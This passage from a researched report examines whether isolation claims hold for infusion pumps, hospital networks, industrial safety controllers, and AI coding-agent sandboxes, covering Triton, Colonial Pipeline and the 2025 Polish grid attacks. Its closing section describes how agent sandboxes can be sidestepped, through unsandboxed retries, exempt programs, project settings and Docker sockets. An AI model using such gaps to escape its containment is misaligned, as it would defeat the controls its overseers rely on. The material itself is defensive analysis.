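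Hospitals have good reasons to connect their infusion pumps to a network. According to KERA's *Smart Medical Devices Call For Smarter Cyber Security* (2015), typing in the dose, concentration and flow rate of a complex order leaves room for serious errors, and a connected pump lets a pharmacist check the order from elsewhere. Hospitals also use the network to send new drug libraries to the pumps.

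An infusion pump that receives its drug library over the network must accept inbound data, so unlike a reactor's safety system, it can't sit behind a one-way outbound link. Its maker can claim at most that the connection is guarded.

### The cable inside Hospira's pumps

Rios first examined the LifeCare PCA, a pump that gives painkillers at the patient's request, and found that anyone on the hospital's network could load a new drug library into it. ICS-CERT, a US Department of Homeland Security team that handles flaws in industrial and medical equipment, began working on the problem with Hospira in May 2014.

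Rios also recommended that Hospira check its other models. Five months later, he learned that Hospira was "not interested" in doing so, according to Naked Security's *Security hole in Hospira hospital drug pumps could let through fatal doses*. He then obtained other models and tested them himself.

The dispute over isolation concerned the software on the main board. Campus Safety Magazine's *Researcher Finds Hacking Vulnerabilities in Hospital's Drug Pumps* (2015) reports that Hospira called Rios's claims impossible because the communications module and the circuit board were not connected. In June 2015 Rios told Wired that Hospira had spoken of "separation" between the two parts, but that a serial data cable joined them and Hospira itself used it to update the pump's software. The updates carried no digital signature, so the board could not verify that software came from Hospira.

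If this account is right, any claim that there was no connection is false. But Rios is the only source for both sides of the exchange. In its statement to journalists that month, Hospira did not mention the cable or repeat the claim of separation. Rios published a photograph of a serial cable, which is good evidence that the cable existed but doesn't show what the board would accept through it.

*Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities (Update A)*, which the US government's ICS-CERT published on 13 May 2015, warned that outsiders could change the LifeCare pump's drug library, software updates and settings. It also reported Hospira's claim that nobody could operate the pump remotely, because a clinician had to stand at the pump and enter a dose before it would deliver anything.

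If the pump's software enforces that rule, an intruder who could replace the main board's software, as Rios said was possible, could presumably remove the rule too. The June version, ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015), left out Hospira's assurance and warned that an attacker might, in the worst case, "impact the core functions of the device". ICS-CERT did not explain the change.

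The public had learned of the first flaws only in spring 2015, about a year after Rios's report, when a second researcher, Jeremy Richards, published his own findings on the LifeCare pump. ICS-CERT issued its first advisory on 5 May, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued a warning on 13 May. Rios published his claims about the other models on 8 June. According to Gaffney (2015), in *Security Researcher Says Additional Hospira Infusion Pumps Vulnerable to Hacking*, the FDA had asked him to hold them back. Rios refused because he thought hospitals deserved to know immediately.

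### What Hospira and the government confirmed

Rios said at least five models were affected. The government's advisories covered most of his claims, but Hospira confirmed remote control of only one pump.

| Pump | What the advisories reported | What Hospira denied or had not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| LifeCare PCA | Outsiders could take over the communications module and upload drug libraries, software updates and settings | Hospira denied that anyone could operate the pump remotely |
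| Plum A+ and Plum A+3 | The module gave outsiders full control by default, and the pump accepted drug libraries and settings from them | Hospira had not confirmed that outsiders could send the pump new software or commands |
| Symbiq | Outsiders could control the pump remotely by combining several flaws | Hospira confirmed the flaw that made this possible |

The Plum findings come from ICS-CERT's *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities* (2015). A later database entry, GCVE (2019), lists software updates and pump commands among what the Plum pumps accept from unknown senders, but omits Hospira's reservation. The entry otherwise closely follows the wording of the 2015 advisory, so it is probably a shortened copy and not new confirmation. The claim that an outsider could change a patient's dose on the LifeCare and Plum pumps therefore rests mainly on Rios.

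The Symbiq evidence is much stronger. ICS-CERT's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015) reports that an attacker could control the pump's operation by combining a newly found flaw with earlier ones. Hospira verified that the new flaw existed and that it affected only the Symbiq. On 31 July the FDA told hospitals that an intruder could change the dose.

In each case, an attacker needed access to the hospital's network. Visitors and patients might already have that access, and someone elsewhere could get it through the internet if the hospital's defences failed. ICS-CERT judged that an attacker with low skill could exploit most of the LifeCare and Plum flaws, and that the last step in controlling a Symbiq took medium skill.

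The FDA "strongly encouraged" hospitals to switch from the Symbiq to other pumps. According to KERA, the agency had never before told hospitals to stop using a particular pump because hackers might get into it. The decision was easier because Hospira had retired the Symbiq two months before the warning, under a plan it announced in 2013. The Plum and LifeCare pumps stayed in use.

Hospitals could take the pumps off the network while they looked for replacements, but staff would then have to update every drug library by hand, which ICS-CERT called labour-intensive and "prone to entry error". Disconnecting a pump therefore lowered the risk of an attack but raised the risk of ordinary mistakes, which may have been the greater danger for many hospitals. On Bombardier's jets, by contrast, disconnecting the entertainment link apparently deprived passengers of a convenience at most.

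Hospira's fixes mostly addressed access from the network. It offered an update for the Symbiq that closed access ports and developed a new version of the LifeCare, which needed FDA clearance before release. ICS-CERT lists five intended improvements in that version, including blocking unauthorised access and removing built-in passwords. None of the five concerns the internal cable or a signature check on the main board's software. The recall papers for the Jeep similarly left out its second chip. Hospira said its newer pump, the Plum 360, had a different architecture and none of the reported flaws.

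### The B. Braun pump and its dock

In August 2021 the security company McAfee published a more detailed study of a different maker's pump, the Infusomat Space from the German company B. Braun. Its researchers worked with Culinda, a medical security company, and also studied the SpaceStation, a dock that connects the pump to the network. *McAfee Enterprise ATR Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Globally Used B. Braun Infusion Pump* (McKee and Laulheret, 2021) reports five previously unknown flaws.

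According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackers could change medication doses by exploiting infusion pump security flaws*, nobody was supposed to be able to send commands directly to the pump. The researchers got around this by taking over the dock, from which they could change the pump's settings. McAfee's *Overmedicated* explains that this was possible because the pump did not verify who was sending it commands or data. The researchers found that an attacker could make the pump deliver twice the intended dose.

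The screen would still show the prescribed amount. McAfee warned that staff might notice the problem only after the patient had received a large amount of the drug, and might then mistake the attack for a malfunction. A nurse may be able to check a single pump's display only against the patient's condition and the fluid left in the bag, while pilots may have a second instrument to compare with a false display.

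The attack worked only if the attacker was on the hospital's network, the pump was attached to a vulnerable communications unit, and both the pump and the unit ran old enough software. All the equipment and software McAfee tested dated from 2017, according to SecurityWeek. The pump also had to be in standby, according to SC Magazine's *Direct patient safety risk posed by infusion pump vulnerability exploit*, so an attacker could not alter it during an infusion. Settings changed in standby could still affect the next patient.

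McAfee told B. Braun about the flaws on 11 January 2021, and B. Braun notified customers in May. When the study appeared, the company replied that the flaws affected a small number of devices with older software and that it had received no reports of anyone exploiting them. The reply did not show that the attack failed on the version tested. In October the US agency CISA published an advisory, *B. Braun Infusomat Space Large Volume Pump (Update A)* (2021), which lists reconfiguring the device and overwriting critical files among the possible effects of exploiting the flaws.

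The Hacker News' *B.Braun Infusomat Pumps* (2021) lists repaired versions for two communications parts, the dock's software and the wireless battery pack. These repairs make it harder to get in from the network. If the pump itself still accepts commands without checking the sender, another flaw in a communications part could reopen the same route.

The B. Braun and Hospira pumps had much the same weakness, but the evidence for it differs. McAfee published a detailed technical study of the B. Braun pump, which other specialists could assess. Rios made claims about more models but published less detail, and Hospira confirmed the most serious claim only for the Symbiq.

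Baxter, another American manufacturer, made an isolation claim that may well be true. Its SIGMA Spectrum pump connects to the network through a separate wireless battery module. In 2014 and 2015 Jared Bird, who worked in security for the hospital group Allina, identified flaws that let outsiders into the module. ICS-CERT's *Baxter SIGMA Spectrum Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015) reports only Baxter's assertion that nobody could control the pump from there. Baxter hired an independent expert, but to confirm something else, that a new version no longer had the three remotely exploitable flaws.

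### Why makers and hospitals relied on each other

All of these attacks began on the hospital's network, so pump makers could treat the hospital's security as the outer barrier. In its June 2015 statement, Hospira said an attacker would have to get through several layers of hospital security, including firewalls. It called these layers "the first and strongest defense against tampering" and described its pumps as an additional layer.

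Hospital staff tended to assume that the network protected the pumps. Brandi Crow, a nurse who became an analyst of medical equipment, told KERA that because pumps were on the hospital's wireless network, "you don't think about anybody really breaching that". Few people saw why anyone would break into a pump. A hospital that was worried could not rewrite the pump's software, and it usually had to rely on the manufacturer's account of what the pump would accept.

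Neither the pump's maker nor the hospital had the whole graph, in the sense used in the lift example. The maker knew what was connected inside the pump but not who could reach it at a particular hospital, while the hospital knew its own network but not that a module might pass new software to the pump's main board. Each could sensibly assume that the other's barrier would make up for a weakness in its own.

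Device manufacturers sometimes also provided a way through the hospital's firewall. In March 2022 the FDA warned about Axeda, a remote support program that several manufacturers had built into their medical devices. Technicians could use it to operate a device's computer over the internet. Flaws in the program could let an attacker take full control of that computer and, in some devices, change how the device worked. A hospital with a strict firewall might still have allowed Axeda traffic because the supplier needed it for repairs.

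### WannaCry and the outer barrier

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them, spread worldwide. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in the United Kingdom, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The worm infected 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, in some cases because staff shut down their own systems as a precaution.

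The worm also infected 595 general practices. It affected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was more than 19,000.

WannaCry was not designed to attack hospitals or change anyone's dose, but it locked computers at 34 of 236 trusts, about one in seven. Anyone who assumed that hospital firewalls would keep intruders away from a pump would have been wrong at those trusts that day. The share of trusts with weak defences was probably higher, because a trust could also escape by luck or because its computers already had Microsoft's update.

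The auditors concluded that either installing that update or managing the internet-facing firewalls properly would have protected the trusts. But trusts generally could not update the computers inside medical equipment themselves and had to wait for the suppliers, whose support was often poor, according to the NHS's technology agency. The agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not make them fix the problems it found.

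### Rules since 2023

US law now puts more of the responsibility on manufacturers. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to include security information when they apply to the FDA to sell a device. They must plan how to handle flaws found after sale, list the device's software components, and maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure.

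This standard is weaker than the 787's ban on all harmful changes. FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), states that no device can be completely secure. The standard's strictness depends largely on how much remaining risk the regulator accepts, as with the security rule proposed for aircraft in 2024.

The guidance contradicts Hospira's 2015 position on hospital networks. The FDA describes these networks as "inherently hostile" in an example of the assumptions a maker should state, and recommends that makers assume an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A pump designed on that assumption would have to check its commands itself. The FDA also says a maker should pass a risk on to a hospital only after assessing the risk and telling the hospital everything relevant about it.

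The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is not binding, and the version of 3 February 2026 changed little of substance. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that this version replaced references to the FDA's old quality rules with references to the new ones. The legal requirement applies when a maker seeks permission to sell a new or changed device, so hospitals can spend years using old pumps that don't meet it. In 2015, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher who had hacked his own insulin pump, told KERA that many hospitals were still using ten-year-old pumps.

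In January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor that displays readings such as heartbeat and blood pressure, and a version sold as the Epsimed MN-120. Once connected to the internet, the monitor sent patient data to an outside address built into its software, and unauthorised users might be able to control it remotely. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not stop the monitor from making an outgoing one. The security company Claroty later attributed the behaviour to insecure design rather than a deliberate back door, but the hospital would be exposed in either case.

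The Contec case fits the pattern only loosely, because the hospital's assumption was false but the maker is not known to have claimed that the monitor was isolated. It is the newest safety alert listed on the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, which includes other news from as late as June 2026. Manufacturers and CISA publish their own warnings, so there may be later ones elsewhere.

### No known injury through a hacked pump

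No attacker is publicly confirmed to have injured a patient by reaching a pump through a hospital network. The FDA, whose list of cybersecurity cases includes the Hospira pumps, says it knows of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents in any of those cases. It also says it knows of no device in clinical use that anyone deliberately targeted. Hospira said in 2015 that nobody had breached its devices in a clinical setting.

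Such an attack could be hard to recognise because faults and typing errors also cause pumps to deliver wrong doses. If McAfee is right, staff might mistake an attack for a malfunction, so a single case could have gone unnoticed. Harm to many patients at one hospital would be more likely to prompt an investigation, though not necessarily one that looked for an intruder.

Ransomware has endangered hospital patients by delaying their care, which does not require access to a pump or any other bedside device. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware at a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city, but prosecutors could not show that the delay caused her death. The evidence is stronger in a London case from 2024, when ransomware disrupted a company that carried out blood tests for several hospitals. King's College Hospital confirmed the following year that a long wait for a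 test result had contributed to a patient's death.

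## Safety controllers and office networks in industry, 2015 to 2026

Industrial companies, like hospitals, depend on office computers as well as equipment that can injure people. Since 2015, intruders who started from office or remote-access systems have cut off electricity in Ukraine, stopped part of a Saudi refinery and halted a turbine in Poland. An American pipeline company also shut down its operations after finding ransomware in its office network. In the Saudi case, the intruders reached the controllers whose only function was to make the plant safe.

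### How a plant's networks are layered

A large plant usually arranges its networks in layers, with a gateway between one layer and the next.

| Layer | What it contains | What it should accept from the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Email, orders, accounts | Internet traffic that passes a firewall |
| Buffer zone | Copies of plant records, servers for remote access | Requests from office staff and suppliers |
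| Control network | Operators' screens, engineers' computers, the controllers that run the process | A short list of permitted traffic |
| Safety instrumented system | Separate controllers that can shut the process down | Ideally nothing |

The buffer zone keeps office staff and suppliers from connecting directly to the machinery. For example, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends copying a plant's operating records to a server in the buffer zone, so that office programs can read them there.

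A safety instrumented system monitors measurements such as pressure and temperature and stops the process if they pass a limit. It has to work even when the control system has failed or is causing the danger. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* describes its controllers as traditionally separate from a plant's other equipment.

In practice the separation is often incomplete. Engineers need a computer to program the safety controllers, and operators want to see the controllers' readings. *TRITON* (Carcano, 2018), a presentation for the Black Hat security conference, lists data exchange, easier maintenance, convenience and lower cost as reasons plants connect the safety system to the control network, although best practice is to give it its own isolated network.

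### Remote access to Ukraine's circuit breakers

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) reports that the attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. They were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information.

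The intruders entered the control systems through remote access that the companies had already set up, so they did not have to defeat the gateway. They used either ordinary remote administration programs or the companies' own control software, which they reached through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets someone outside work as if they were inside. The companies believed that the intruders had obtained valid logins beforehand. The gateways therefore let them in as they would an employee, much as BMW's gateway forwarded an intruder's diagnostic messages because they looked like a mechanic's.

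The intruders also used the network to schedule disconnections of the backup power supplies for the companies' servers, so they could switch off both the main supply and the backup. They erased computers and disabled communication devices at substations, which the American investigators took as an attempt to slow the repairs.

The investigators based this account on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence independently. They considered the interviews consistent with each other and with the documents they found. Exactly how the attackers got in is less certain. All three companies had found a malicious program called BlackEnergy on their computers, but the investigators did not know whether it had played any part.

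CISA advises companies to use a one-way link when outsiders should only monitor equipment, because a "read only" setting is software that an intruder might change. An electricity company's own staff have to operate breakers at distant substations, so for them CISA recommends stronger login checks and remote access that an operator switches on for a limited time. With that time limit, the intruders could have used remote access only while it was switched on.

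### The key at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. According to E&E News, an American energy news service, its emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, although the engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong. Investigators found that intruders had been trying to rewrite the programs in the complex's Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. The intruders' software became known as Triton.

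The intruders first entered the office network through a poorly configured firewall, then crossed the buffer zone into the control network. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that they went through a server that stored the plant's operating data and used an administrator's stolen login to reach an engineer's computer. This gave them access to the computer that programmed the safety controllers. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who helped lead the first investigation, said the plant "on paper had a secure architecture" but the firewall protecting the buffer zone was insecure.

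The safety system was connected to the control network against standard advice, but each controller also had a physical key switch on its front. In the "run" position the controller rejects changes to its program, and in the "program" position it accepts them. Nobody can turn a key over a network, so this protection did not depend on a firewall. The intruders could overwrite only controllers whose switches someone had left in the "program" position. They compromised at least six, which suggests that leaving the key there was a habit at the plant rather than one engineer's mistake.

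The shutdown was apparently an accident. A Triconex controller has several processors that check each other's output. When the intruders' changes caused a mismatch between the processors, the controllers shut the process down, as they were designed to do in case of an internal fault. If the changes had worked, the controllers might have appeared normal while no longer protecting anyone. Gutmanis said the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

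Nobody was hurt, and the intruders' final aim is unknown. Taking over the safety controllers would not have guaranteed a disaster, because plants also have protections such as mechanical relief valves, which open under pressure whatever a computer does. But it would have removed the protection the plant relied on for many of the cases a valve can't handle.

The plant had missed a warning in June, when one of the controllers shut down for no obvious reason. Gutmanis said that Schneider Electric had treated this as a mechanical fault and should have investigated further. Schneider replied that its staff had not been on site. It said that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting their power had erased the memory that might have revealed an attack. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant. The plant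 restarted, and the intruders kept their access for two more months.

Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the August shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. That figure is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's statement that the whole facility stopped. E&E News puts the company's sales at more than $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day, so a complete ten-day shutdown would have affected roughly $250 million of sales. Either most of the complex kept running, as E&E News's account suggests, or the estimate leaves out most of the loss.

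The US government attributed Triton to a Russian state research institute. The software worked on only one model of controller and a narrow range of versions, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*. The intruders had therefore put a lot of work into one kind of target, and would have had to develop a new attack for a plant with different equipment.

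Schneider told its customers to isolate their safety networks and remove the key after each change, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) also recommended an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the "program" position. This is an easy way to catch a forgotten key, but an intruder who already controls those screens might be able to hide the alarm, as Stuxnet hid its sabotage behind recordings of normal readings.

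### Two layers that fail together

Safety engineers justify a separate safety system with the arithmetic used earlier for a lift's two brakes. Suppose the pressure in a tank sometimes rises too high. The control system should bring it down, but fails on 1 in 100 of these occasions, which engineers call *demands*. The safety system should then stop the process, but it also fails on 1 in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on 1 in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100).

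Now suppose a network path reaches both layers, and on 1 demand in 1,000 someone has used it to disable both. Each layer still fails on 1 in 100 demands overall, so an engineer testing either layer alone would notice no change.

Let *q* be the chance that the shared path defeats both layers, and *r* the chance that a given layer fails for its own reasons when the shared path does not defeat them. Each layer's overall failure rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* = 0.01. With *q* = 0.001, this gives *r* ≈ 0.009. The chance that both layers fail is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*², which is about 0.00108, or 1 in 925. The shared path makes a joint failure almost 11 times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently.

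| How often the shared path defeats both layers | How often both layers fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 5,050 demands |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 925 demands |
| 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100 demands |

Better equipment for each layer hardly helps. If each layer's own failures fell tenfold, to about 1 in 1,000 demands, but the shared path still defeated both layers on 1 demand in 1,000, the chance of both failing would fall only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 999. The plant would gain far more from removing the path or turning a key.

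These numbers are invented, and even the formula understates the risk from an attack because it assumes that a demand happens by chance. Intruders who have taken over the control system can disable the safety system and then raise the pressure themselves, in which case both layers almost certainly fail. The risk then depends on the chance that somebody gets that far in a given year, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

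A plant can claim the 1 in 10,000 figure only if it has checked for shared paths between its control and safety systems, and such a check would have found one at Petro Rabigh. The attack there is not evidence that the two systems usually fail together, because the intruders needed months of access, specialised software and several switches in the wrong position, and they still made a mistake that led to their discovery.

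### Colonial Pipeline stops its own fuel

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel to much of the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network. The control centre's operations supervisor ordered a shutdown, which staff began at about 5:55. By 6:10, all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said in written testimony to Congress that the company had acted to keep the malicious software from spreading to the network that controls the pipeline, "if it had not already". He told senators that he had feared far worse consequences because of the uncertainty, Fortune (2021) reported. US authorities later found no evidence that the attack had affected the operational systems, according to KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*.

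The barrier between the two networks may have kept the intruders out of the control network, but Colonial stopped pumping fuel anyway. The words "if it had not already" show that its managers could not rule out that the intruders had crossed over. If they had been sure of the barrier, they could have disconnected the office network and kept pumping.

They could have thought the barrier was good and still been right to stop. If an accident caused by intruders would cost 100 times as much as a shutdown, stopping is cheaper whenever the chance of such an accident is above 1%. A manager who was 98% sure that the control network was safe should therefore still stop. A barrier can keep a dangerous system running during an attack only if the operators can become very confident in it within an hour or so.

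When Colonial Pipeline paid the ransom, it did not know how deeply the intruders had got into its systems. Even with backups of its data, it would have needed days to find out how much damage the attack had done, as KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack* reports. Although the company had been spending an average of $40 million a year on cybersecurity, it had no plan specifically for ransomware.

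According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, the company was able to return only some segments of the pipeline to manual operation because many of the older workers who knew how to run it by hand had been retiring. Its executives decided that paying the ransom would be faster.

A company may also have to stop operating if its office computers go down, even if it trusts the barrier completely, because it needs them to take orders or send bills. An isolation claim does not cover this dependence. NCSC now tells operators to ask whether the failure of a business system could shut down an industrial process.

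### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published the following month by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity response teams, describes the attackers' aim as purely destructive.

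Each wind or solar farm used a single device as both its firewall and its entry point for remote users. The device was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many of the farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but the same device enforced the divisions, so attackers with administrator access to it could reach any segment. This matches the case in the lift example where whoever controls the touchscreen can rewrite the gateway's rules.

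The attackers destroyed the equipment that let the grid operators monitor and control the sites remotely. The sites kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on that equipment. CERT Polska cautions that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, but says that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

A stricter kind of separation seems to have protected the grid operators. They typically require a wind farm to exchange data with them over a serial link, which carries a narrow set of control messages rather than general network traffic. CERT Polska considers it harder to attack an operator's network from a compromised farm over such a link. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes no intrusion into an operator's own control system, although the attackers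 were active on an operator's private mobile network from 18 December. The serial link limited what the attackers could easily do, but they may never have tested it, since the analysis describes no attempt to get in that way.

The follow-up shows how the attackers got around it. At one wind farm, the serial link ran through a mobile router, which also had an ordinary network connection for technicians to manage it. The operator had set requirements for the serial link but none for the management connection. The attackers took over the router through that connection and entered the private mobile network, which the grid operator used to communicate with equipment at many sites.

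This network was separate from the internet, but any device on it could contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. The controller still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's own control network. The attackers used it to stop several other controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

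The attackers had also tried and failed to log in to the plant's main firewall, but this made no difference because they were already behind it, like the worm that entered Davis-Besse through the consultant's line. The router and the controller were both bridging components, and each belonged to a different site. A complete cable diagram of the heating plant would not have shown that a wind farm was, in effect, on the same network.

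The plant's staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. They first blamed contractors doing maintenance at the time, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The first explanation was an ordinary fault, as it was at Petro Rabigh in June 2017, so there may well be other attacks that nobody has recognised.

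At the larger plant, separation did little to stop the attack. The attackers had obtained powerful accounts after months inside and could move freely between the plant's systems. Security software on its computers recognised their destructive program and blocked it.

Monitoring also allowed the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department in Massachusetts to find and remove an intrusion after a warning from the FBI. Robert Lee, whose company Dragos supplied the monitoring system, told a House subcommittee in July 2025 that most companies don't monitor their control networks this way, according to SANS Institute's *Defense is Doable* (2025). Lee has an obvious interest in saying so, but what happened at the Polish plants supports his claim. Monitoring software allowed the larger plant to stop the attack, while intruders spent 11 days in the smaller plant's control network before anyone noticed.

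### Official advice in 2026

NCSC published its guidance in 2026 with agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies accept that plants need connections, much as Byres argued in 2011, rather than calling for a return to air gaps. They ask companies to justify each connection in writing and make a senior person responsible for its risks.

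Several of its recommendations would have helped in the cases above. The guidance says that connections should start inside the control network and go outwards, and that a supplier who needs access should go through an intermediary in the buffer zone that opens the connection only while the work is being done. It also warns that a network diagram may leave out a radio link that is part of the plant's perimeter, which is close to what happened in Poland.

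The NCSC recommends data diodes where a plant only needs to send data out, but it advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions and letting software on the trusted side handle what arrives. Even if each diode worked correctly, the pair would form an ordinary two-way connection whose safety depends on that software.

The recommendation most relevant to Colonial is to prepare and regularly test an *isolation plan*, a procedure for cutting a control network off from everything outside while the process keeps running. The plan gives the people on duty an alternative to stopping everything. A plant with a data diode may be able to leave that link in place and keep sending out its readings. Isolation helps only if the intruders have not yet reached the control network, so the staff still need a way to check for them there.

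CERT Polska advises owners of private mobile networks to stop devices from contacting each other unless there is a need. It says a plant that cannot check how such a network is set up should trust it no more than it trusts the internet. It found that the arrangement the attackers used was common in Poland, and it believes the same is true in other countries.

NCSC describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements, and acknowledges that many companies can't do everything at once. Industrial equipment lasts for decades, and some of it can no longer receive security updates. NCSC recommends putting newer, replaceable gateways in front of such equipment until the company can retire it. In the meantime, the safety of the old controllers depends on the gateway and on an accurate list of their connections.

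## How AI agents are sandboxed and what each layer promises, 2023 to 2026

An industrial controller may keep the same few connections for decades, but a tool-using AI agent needs several from the start. Meta's guidance *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, that manages its owner's inbox and has to open messages from strangers, search old mail and send replies. An agent that writes software needs the project's files, a command line to run programs, web access for manuals and software packages, and logins for services such as code-sharing sites.

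The files and web pages an AI agent reads may contain text written by strangers. A command line lets the agent do almost anything its user can do. A web request can send data out as well as fetch a page, and a login lets the agent act in its owner's name. In a guide for its technical staff, the University of Cambridge points out that the computer running an agent usually holds cloud credentials, login keys and access to live systems. It recommends isolating the agent because the damage a misled agent can do depends on what it can reach.

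The agent also needs a connection to its language model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that isolation does not change what the agent sends to the model. Claims about agent sandboxes therefore usually cover the commands an agent runs or the machine it runs them on, not everything the agent is connected to.

### What two developers claim and exclude

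Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software. The quotations below come from Anthropic's sandbox documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

| Product | What the developer claims | What the developer excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | "a boundary that the operating system enforces around the shell commands" | "Sandboxing reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary." |
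| Codex on the user's computer | "an OS-enforced sandbox that limits what it can touch" | On one check of network addresses: it "reduces DNS rebinding risk, but it does not eliminate it" |
| Codex on OpenAI's servers | "isolated OpenAI-managed containers, preventing access to your host system or unrelated data" | Offline while the agent works, "unless you enable internet access for that environment" |
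| Codex in a customer's own container | "substantial protection" | With Codex's own sandbox off, "a malicious project can exfiltrate anything available inside the devcontainer" |

Almost all of these are guarded-connection claims. The claim for Codex on OpenAI's servers comes closest to a no-connection claim, but it holds only until a customer turns on internet access. Both companies publish their exclusions in far more detail than Boeing or Hospira did, so a patient customer can work out much of the graph.

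### Limits on each command

The operating system can check every file a program opens and every connection it tries to make. Unlike an instruction telling the model to behave, these checks create a boundary that Anthropic notes "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that store passwords and keys. Users must turn the sandbox on, and if it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen otherwise. Codex sandboxes commands by default and gives them no network access.

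Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the file-reading tool may still be able to open it. The sandbox also does not cover *MCP servers*, programs that connect an agent to services such as a calendar or a database. MCP servers on the user's computer run with all of the user's privileges, so any of them could be a bridging component.

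Some commands run outside the sandbox by design. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and if the command already has standing permission, the retry needs no further approval. Users can also exempt programs that do not work in the sandbox, such as Docker, which runs containers. Anthropic warns that the agent may write a file in its own folder and have an exempt program act on it.

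The agent must also not be able to loosen its own restrictions. The lift gateway had this weakness, because the touchscreen could rewrite its rules. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from writing to the files that hold its permissions, and Codex does the same for its settings folder in a project. But a project that the user downloads can contain its own settings. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, these could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had turned it off in their personal settings. A project can no longer override the user's choice to turn it off.

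### Containers and virtual machines

A developer can instead put the whole agent, with its file tools and MCP servers, inside one boundary. A container gives programs their own view of the files and the network, but they still share the host computer's *kernel*, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose the host. Anthropic rates isolation as "Setup dependent" for containers and "Excellent (with correct setup)" for virtual machines, but does not give measured failure rates for either.

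Agents often need Docker to build and test software, and a common mistake is to give an agent's container access to the host's Docker socket, the channel through which programs send commands to Docker. Docker warns that this gives the agent full access to the user's environment. Its own product for agents instead runs a separate copy of Docker inside a small virtual machine.

Even a perfect virtual machine usually shares the project folder with the host, because the user wants the finished work. Anthropic warns that the agent can modify code in a folder it can write to. If the user later runs that code outside the virtual machine, it runs with the user's permissions. The folder is a bridging component, much like the memory sticks that staff carry onto a plant floor.

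### Permitted destinations and intermediaries

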